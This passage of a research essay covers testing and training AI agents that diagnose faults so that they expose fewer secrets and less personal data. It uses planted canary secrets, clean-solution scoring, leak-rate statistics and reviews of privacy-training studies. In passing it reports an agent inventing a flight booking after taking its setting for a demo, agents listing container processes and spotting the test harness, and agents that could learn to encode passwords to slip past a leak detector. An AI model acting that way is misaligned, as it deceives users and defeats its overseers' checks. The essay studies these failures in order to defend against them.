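4. Give the agent an ordinary shell. Replaying recorded answers would make runs easier to compare, but the agent could then ask only questions that somebody had recorded in advance. It couldn't write a command that prints "set" or "missing" instead of a password, which is the behavior the test should reward.

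5. Search every destination for the planted values after the run. The agent must not be able to change the records the tester searches.

6. Repeat the test with other kinds of work. The tester could ask the same agent to add a small feature to the same service with the same planted data. After sorting the steps in all the runs by purpose, the tester could calculate the disproportion ratio, at least for that mix of tasks.

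The fifth step needs a separate record for each place the output can go:

| Destination | What the tester searches |
|---|---|
| Context window and provider's records | Every request to the model, copied on its way to the provider |
| Local transcript | The session file on the agent's machine |
| Build log | The log as other teams would see it, after any masking |
| Trace store | The exported session events |
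| Files | Temporary files, code changes and saved commands |
| Outside services | Every request the agent sends over the network |
| Final answer | The agent's report to the user |

The tester should search for exact copies, common encodings and long fragments of each secret. An agent can reword personal data, so a model can help check for it by answering narrow factual questions, such as whether the build log contains a certain customer's address. Baek and colleagues had people check a sample of the model's judgments, and they agreed with 99.3% of those in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

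Results should be reported separately for each destination. A company might accept its provider holding a password for 30 days but not the same password appearing in a public build log.

### Scoring two agents

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 of these tasks. Agent A solves 70 and exposes planted data in 30. Agent B solves 66 and exposes planted data in 3. Agent A would rank first on a test of fault-finding alone and Agent B on a test of privacy alone, but an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for privacy.

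A better measure is the number of clean solutions, meaning tasks that the agent solves without exposing more than the least revealing route does. Suppose the results are as follows, and that in every task this route exposes nothing:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, no exposure (clean) | 48 | 64 |
| Solved, with exposure | 22 | 2 |
| Not solved, no exposure | 22 | 33 |
| Not solved, with exposure | 8 | 1 |

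B has 16 more clean solutions than A, although it solves four fewer tasks. The tester has to record both results for every task, because the totals alone don't determine the number of clean solutions. If all of A's 30 exposures had happened in tasks it solved, it would have only 40 clean solutions. If they had all happened in the 30 tasks it failed, it would have 70, more than B.

Counting clean solutions also deals with a problem that Baek and colleagues ran into. They leave out a safety criterion if the agent never reached the risky step, so that an agent can't look safe just by failing early. In one run, an agent asked to summarize reports read only their titles and never saw the sensitive data inside. The model grading the run rated this safe, but a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested the agent's care with sensitive data. In diagnosis, leaving a sensitive file closed is often the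 right choice, but an agent should get credit for it only if it also finds the fault.

Giving no credit at all for a solution with an exposure may be too strict. Suppose that an exposure instead removes a fraction p of a solution's value:

Agent A: 70 − 22p

Agent B: 66 − 2p

The scores are equal when p is 0.2, so B is better whenever an exposure removes more than a fifth of a solution's value. If an exposure halved the value, as a forbidden operation halves the score in Tian and colleagues' benchmark, A would score 59 and B 65. The formula leaves out exposures in tasks the agents failed, which would count further against A. It also treats every exposure as equally bad, whether the agent copied one test password to a private file or a thousand addresses to a public log.

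### How much can 100 runs prove?

A's lead of four solved tasks could easily be luck, because the standard error of that difference is about 6.6 points if we treat the two agents' results as independent samples. On the same assumption, B's lead of 16 clean solutions is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference in exposures, 30 against 3, is more than five standard errors.

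Rare leaks are much harder to measure. Suppose a third agent completes 100 runs without leaking anything. If its true leak rate were 3%, the chance of this would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

An agent that leaks in 3% of runs has about a one in 20 chance of completing 100 runs without a leak. One in 20 is the usual threshold for ruling out a possibility, so 100 runs without a leak are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, an agent that diagnosed 1,000 faults a month would leak about 30 times.

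If an agent has no leaks in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a leak. Agent B's three exposures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Running 10 tasks 10 times each gives less information than running 100 different tasks once, because an agent that handles a task safely the first time will probably do so again. The calculations also apply only to the conditions tested. For example, Singapore and Korea used the same models and shared task designs, but built their testing software separately. On one set of six tasks, the same model met every criterion in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's.

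### When an agent can tell that it is in a test

Canary secrets planted for a test should have the format and randomness of real ones, and fake card numbers should pass the usual checksum. An agent might sensibly print a value such as `FAKE_KEY_123` because it is obviously harmless, so the test wouldn't show how carefully the agent handles real secrets. The tester can keep a private list of the planted values instead of putting a visible mark in each one. The surrounding data should also look real, since a customer table full of people called John Doe would reveal that the agent is being tested.

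Models may also recognize a test from other clues. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fu and colleagues wrote their own instructions in plain text and avoided phrases that sound like AI writing. In Baek and colleagues' tasks, agents openly mentioned the simulation only when booking flights. When the booking site wouldn't open, one agent decided it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation.

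Diagnosis makes this problem worse because the agent is supposed to inspect its surroundings. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents in three runs listed the programs running in their container. Two saw the command running the experiment, and the third saw the program blocking forbidden requests. An agent looking for a fault might well list the running programs too, so the tester should keep the testing software on a separate machine.

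An agent may be unusually careful if it recognizes a privacy test, or less careful with fake data if it takes the task for a demo, so the results could be biased either way. A tester could estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious clues that they are artificial. Alternatively, a company could plant canary secrets in its own live systems and watch for copies during ordinary work. The agent would then not be in an artificial setting, but nobody would know in advance the least revealing way to diagnose each fault.

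### Which exposures were necessary?

People may also disagree about whether an agent needed to see what it printed. The tester knows that the database address is wrong, so checking only five settings looks obvious. An agent that knows only that payments are failing has more reason to look widely. To avoid judging with hindsight, the tester could give the same tasks to experienced engineers who don't know the answers, ask them to expose as little as possible, and see what they expose.

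Even careful experts miss valid routes. Wang and colleagues revised 9.4% of the evidence lists for *Cloud-OpsBench* after independent reviewers checked them. They also checked 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence and found that five had used a valid route that was not on the list. An agent might likewise find a route that reveals less than the tester's, and the tester should then adopt it as the new standard. Mistakes in the standard matter even more if a developer also uses the scores as training rewards.

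Some faults, such as a crash caused by one unusual character in a customer's name, can't be diagnosed without exposing sensitive data. In those tasks, the tester should count only what the agent exposed beyond the value it needed for the diagnosis.

If reviewers still disagree about some exposures, the tester can calculate the score with and without them. If reviewers excused 10 of the 22 exposures in the tasks that agent A solved, A would have 58 clean solutions, still fewer than B's 64. A would match B only if they excused 16 of the 22 and neither of B's two exposures.

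## How can agents be trained to diagnose with less exposure?

A test with planted secrets could also be used to train agents, because it records whether each session found the fault and what the agent exposed. It isn't clear whether anyone has trained an agent this way. Among the closest studies, several train a model to keep private facts out of a message and another trains an agent to find faults in cloud services, but none rewards an agent for finding a fault while printing less.

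### Keeping private facts out of a message

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times. A formula or another model gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach models which flows of information are proper. They had GPT-4 write 729 small tasks, such as messaging a restaurant to book a private event. Each task mixes facts that the message needs, such as the number of guests, with facts that it should leave out, such as medical notes. The model first reasons about which facts belong, then writes the message. If it follows the required format, the reward is:

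reward = (share of required keywords in the message) − (share of restricted keywords in the message)

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) reports that after training on 590 of the tasks, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of its messages, up from 29.7%. A Mistral model of similar size went from 24.5% to 73.4%. The test set had only 73 tasks, but the models also leaked less on PrivacyLens, a separate test of agents that use tools.

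Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, kept the agent unchanged and trained a second model, the instructor, to advise it. In their simulations, someone asks an agent for several facts about a person, only some of which it may share. The instructor reads each tool result and advises the agent, for example, to decline the request for a credit score. The team trained the instructor on 185 sessions in which the agent had leaked something. In 100 new scenarios, the agent withheld 36.8% of the facts it should have withheld when it had no protection, 70.0% with an untrained instructor, and 94.2% with the trained one. With the trained instructor, it still shared 80.6% of the facts it was supposed to share, almost the same share as without protection.

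Both methods would act too late for the payments agent, because they train a model on what it passes on once private facts are already in its context. Lan's reward checks only the final message, so the model can repeat every restricted fact in its reasoning without a penalty. A payments agent trained this way might learn to leave passwords out of its report but still run `env`.

### How little does a model need?

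Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) come closer to the rule of minimal disclosure in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, though their method is a search and does not train agents. They hide every sensitive detail they can in a user's message to a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer gets worse, they restore a little information at a time, either as a vaguer description or in full, until the answer is good enough again.

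On everyday requests, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the sensitive details in full. It could do without 85.7% and needed only a vaguer version of the rest. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% in full. But when Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details they would need, the models predicted poorly and tended to share too much.

A team therefore can't just ask a model which diagnostic route reveals the least and train the agent on its answer. The team would have to try the routes. For the payments fault, it could first show the agent only the names of the settings, then whether each is set, and keep adding detail until the agent finds the wrong address. This search can be slow because eight details with three choices each have 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, although the search stops at the first one that works.

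### An agent trained on cloud faults

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on diagnosis. Its system divides the work among several models: the Observer decides what to investigate, while others run the commands and condense the output. The team trained only on successful sessions, although the subtitle describes turning failed ones into training signals. A separate model then rewrote failed sessions into better plans, which the Observer received as advice on its next attempt.

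Neither of the system's two rewards counts disclosure. The Observer's reward grades each decision on six points:

| What the reward grades | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning behind the next investigation | 30% |
| Choice of the right service or component | 30% |
| Accuracy of the summary of the previous step | 15% |
| Type of action | 10% |
| Output format | 10% |
| Suitable level of confidence | 5% |

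The summary earns points for citing specific error messages, so training could even reward repeating a message that contains a password. The reward for rewritten plans is based on whether a plan is valid, complete, correct and effective.

Training on 23 tasks raised the Observer's success rate on 63 others from 33.7% to 42.9%. Nearly all the net gain came from tasks that require only detecting whether something is wrong. On tasks that require locating the fault, success fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. The trained models also took about nine more exploratory steps, although the paper elsewhere attributes the drop to stopping too early. More steps give an agent more chances to print something sensitive, and nothing in the reward discourages that.

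Before training, a program called the Purifier cuts each successful session down to the fewest commands that led to the diagnosis. That could teach agents to disclose more, because `env` is one command and the careful route to the payments fault took six. To reduce exposure, the Purifier would have to minimize what the commands reveal instead of how many there are.

### Examples and preference pairs

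The simplest way to combine the two kinds of training is to train a model on examples of good sessions. A team would run an agent on many faults in a test system with canary secrets, and keep the sessions in which the agent found the fault without exposing anything. It would then train the model to produce the commands in those sessions but not the tools' output, so that the model doesn't memorize that output. If the agent rarely produces such sessions, engineers can write some themselves.

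*It Takes Two* (2026), a paper on training models to respect context, points out that good examples are expensive to make and that a model can go wrong once its work departs from them. For instance, if the agent in every example finds the fault among the five database settings, an agent trained on them may not know what to do about a fault in a sixth setting except run `env`.

Preference pairs add a bad example to each good one:

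1. The agent attempts the same fault several times.
2. The team picks two sessions that both found the fault, one of which exposed less.
3. The training makes the less revealing session more likely relative to the other.

Both sessions need to find the fault, because otherwise the model may learn only that successful sessions are better. Canary secrets make it easy to tell which session exposed more secrets, but comparing exposure of personal data requires judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared messages written by agents, and two people judging the same pair agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to choose the more private of two texts, and it matched people's choices 71% of the time, or 89% where people largely agreed with each other.

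Training on pairs of two good answers could make the agent worse at finding the fault by either route. Lan explains that direct preference optimization, a common way of training on pairs, can make both answers less likely as it widens the gap between them. In one of Lan's tests, which used general preference pairs, a model's score on math problems fell from 81.7% to 71.3% after this training. A corrected version of the method kept the score at 80.1%.

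### A reward with a penalty for exposure

Reinforcement learning can use every session, including the failures. The simplest suitable reward is:

reward = S − w × E

S is 1 if the agent finds the fault and 0 if it doesn't. E is 1 if the session exposes anything and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the size of the penalty for an exposure relative to the reward for a solved task.

Agent A, from the scoring example, solves 70 of 100 tasks and exposes data in 30. Agent B solves 66 and exposes data in 3. Their average rewards are:

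Agent A: 0.70 − 0.30w

Agent B: 0.66 − 0.03w

B scores higher when 0.27w is more than 0.04, which means w is above about 0.15. This threshold is lower than the one-fifth in the scoring example because the reward also counts exposures in tasks the agents failed.

| Weight | Agent A | Agent B | An agent that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.645 | 0 |
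| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0 |

The right weight also depends on what counts as one exposure. If E were the number of secrets printed, the penalty for running `env` at the threshold weight would be 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, more than the reward for finding the fault.

A weight that ranks two finished agents correctly may still train an agent badly at first. Lan and Yang both use a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the payments agent makes four attempts and w is 0.5:

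| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow checks, fault found | 1.0 | +0.75 |
| `env`, fault found | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Gives up, nothing exposed | 0 | −0.25 |
| `env`, fault not found | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The successful attempt with `env` scores above the average, so training makes the agent more likely to use `env` again. In this group, only a weight above 1 would prevent that, and then giving up would score higher than finding the fault with `env`. The problem shrinks as the agent improves. If three of the four attempts find the fault with narrow checks, the average is 0.875 and the attempt with `env` scores well below that. So it may help to train on examples of narrow checks first and use the reward only once the agent can do them.

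### Leaks that the detector misses

A reward can penalize only the exposures that a detector catches. If the detector caught 36% of them, the share of secrets that TruffleHog found in Gorijala's test, a penalty weight of 0.15 would act like one of about 0.05. The team could compensate by raising the weight to about 0.41, but only if the detector missed exposures at random. Training makes the misses less random, because an attempt that happens to print a password in an encoded form, or split over two lines, gets a higher reward than one that prints it plainly. The agent may therefore learn to print passwords in those forms without intending to hide them.

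Tamber and colleagues point out that a model can avoid the penalty in Lan's keyword reward by rewording a restricted fact. They also found that 37 of the 729 tasks both reward and penalize the same text, and that about a tenth of the restricted keywords have four characters or fewer, so they may match unrelated text.

But their own experiment suggests that rewording private facts was not the main thing models learned. They trained small models with Lan's reward and had stronger models grade the results, using people's comments on similar messages as a guide. The leak rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 74.6% to 42.9%. If the model had only been rewording the private facts, the graders should have caught most of them. But an agent with a shell has many more ways to transform text, so this result is only mildly reassuring about diagnosis.

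A team can keep a second detector out of the training and run it on the same sessions. If the first detector reports fewer leaks over time while the second doesn't, the agent is probably learning to get past the first. Tamber and colleagues similarly used different models for the reward and the final grading. Searching for encoded and partial copies of the canary secrets also helps, but the team has to add each new disguise as it finds it.

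### Agents that give up

A heavy penalty for exposure can teach an agent to do nothing. In the table of weights, Agent A scores worse than an idle agent once the weight w is above about 2.3. If nobody can diagnose a fault without seeing a sensitive value, giving up scores better than diagnosing it at any weight above 1.

Wen and colleagues saw this effect when they rewarded their instructor only for privacy. The agent withheld 97.4% of the information it should have withheld but shared only 48.0% of what it should have shared. When they rewarded both goals from the start, the agent shared 87.4% but withheld only 45.0%. They got the result described earlier, 94.2% withheld and 80.6% shared, by training for 400 steps on privacy alone and then 200 on both goals.

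The same order might not work for diagnosis. Wen's agent could already share facts, and the instructor only had to learn when to stop it. An agent that has never found a fault with narrow checks might learn to do nothing during the privacy stage, and then have no successful sessions to learn from.

Tamber and colleagues used a different remedy, subtracting up to four points from messages much shorter than the examples. With their best reward, a small model called Nemotron-3-Nano-4B leaked in 28.6% of cases, down from 56.1%, and left out needed information slightly less often. But with another of their rewards and the same penalty for short messages, it left out needed information 62.4% of the time, up from 53.4%. Message length is only a rough sign of usefulness. In diagnosis, a tester can use a better one by checking whether the agent found the fault.

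As in testing, the penalty should cover only avoidable exposure. When the agent needs a sensitive value, a team could give it partial credit for asking a person to look instead. If w is 0.5, asking must earn more than 0.5 to score higher than finding the fault with an avoidable exposure. But if asking earns 0.9, the agent may never investigate.

*It Takes Two* argues that combining both goals in one number causes the trouble. Its method gives one copy of the model written reasons for including each needed fact, and another copy written reasons for leaving out each private one. The model then learns to write text to which both copies assign high probability. The paper reports better results than Lan's reward on both goals together. Someone still has to decide how much an exposure matters when choosing how much weight each copy gets.

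### Which step was to blame?

Training has to penalize the exposure itself rather than the resulting harm, because a thief may use a password months after an agent printed it, as the Cursor breach suggests. Canary secrets, which are fake credentials planted to detect leaks, make it easy to trace an exposure to a particular command.

Assigning blame within a session is harder. Suppose an agent exposes a secret by running `env` as its third command, then finds the fault with its fortieth. If the training gives the whole session one score, it discourages the other 39 commands as much as `env`. A fairer rule would give each command credit for the final result, minus the penalty for any exposure from that command onward. This rule wouldn't penalize the 37 commands after `env`, but it would still penalize the two before it, even if they were harmless.

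Wen and colleagues cut each failed session just before the advice that failed to prevent the first leak. The instructor then writes new advice, the agent takes one more action, and the reward depends only on that action. For the payments agent, a team could cut the session just before `env` and compare several possible next commands. The trained instructor did well, but Wen and colleagues varied the reward and the number of training scenarios, not the cut, so their results don't show how much the cut contributed. Scoring a single action also can't show whether a narrow check will eventually lead to the fault, so the team would still need to score some complete sessions.

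Sometimes an agent exposes a secret even though every step it took was reasonable. For example, it might search an ordinary log for an error and find a password in the matching line. It would learn little from one penalty for this, but over thousands of sessions with secrets planted in different places, the penalties would average out to roughly the real risk of each kind of command.

### Should training use real sessions?

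Records of real work contain faults that nobody would think to invent, along with the confusing logs and half-finished changes around them. Yang and colleagues suggest using companies' past incident records as a starting point for training. Tamber and colleagues wrote artificial scenarios instead because collecting and sharing real ones "would itself be a privacy violation."

The most useful sessions for this training are those that exposed something, because they teach an agent what to avoid, but they are also the most dangerous to keep. A company that saves them builds an archive of exposed secrets and personal data, much like the traces stolen from Cursor. A model can also memorize parts of its training data and repeat them later. Rotating passwords and keys first makes both risks much smaller for those secrets, but it doesn't protect personal data.

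Wen's way of cutting sessions could help. If a company keeps only the part of each session before the exposure, the record of the payments session ends before `env` prints anything. The company would still have to check the earlier steps for other sensitive data. It would also need a working copy of the service to run the agent's new commands on.

The best compromise is probably to keep a description of the fault and discard the data from the session. An engineer could note that an update had mistyped a database address, recreate the mistake in a test system with canary secrets, and delete the original session. The test would be less realistic, and faults that appear only on a busy live system would be hard to recreate.

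Training on the company's own machines is another partial solution. Yang and colleagues chose a model small enough for this, partly because of companies' privacy rules. But in their experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rewritten plans during training. A company that used an outside model to grade plans this way would send its real sessions to another provider.

### Would an instruction work as well?

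Telling an agent to be careful is much cheaper than training it. Three of the studies compare the two approaches, though none of them on diagnosis:

| Study and measure | Neither | Written instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan: helpful actions that leak, Qwen2.5-7B (lower is better) | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Tamber and colleagues: messages that neither leak nor omit, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (higher is better) | 19.1% | 21.6% | 32.6% |
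| Wen and colleagues: combined score for withholding and sharing (higher is better) | 66.3% | 66.5% | 86.5% |

Training outperformed instructions in each comparison, but the table understates how well instructions can work. When Wen and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the instruction after studying failures, the combined score rose to 83.8%, close to the trained instructor's 86.5%. The trained instructor had a larger advantage against attackers who had adapted to each defense, withholding 79.5% of what it should have, compared with 55.1% for the rewritten instruction.

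Instructions also work better with stronger models. In Tamber's study, adding one rule about the relationship between sender and recipient cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. With that rule, 70.7% of GPT-5.5's messages neither leaked anything nor left out anything needed, about twice the rate of the best small model after training. A company would probably get better results from a stronger model with a good instruction than from a small model with special training.

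Other evidence is less favorable to instructions. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. In the same study, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. Tamber's results are more mixed, since with the added rule Claude Opus 4.7 left out needed information more often (16.5% of the time instead of 10.8%), while GPT-5.5 did so slightly less often. Some coding agents in Roleke's test also disobeyed their instructions.

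A company that rents its model may not be able to retrain it, but it could train a separate instructor to advise the agent. Wen's team did this on a single graphics card, and the instructor also improved agents built on models it had not trained with. Wen's instructor gives advice only after a tool has returned something, and by then the payments agent may already have run `env`. For diagnosis, the instructor would also have to give advice before the agent's first command.
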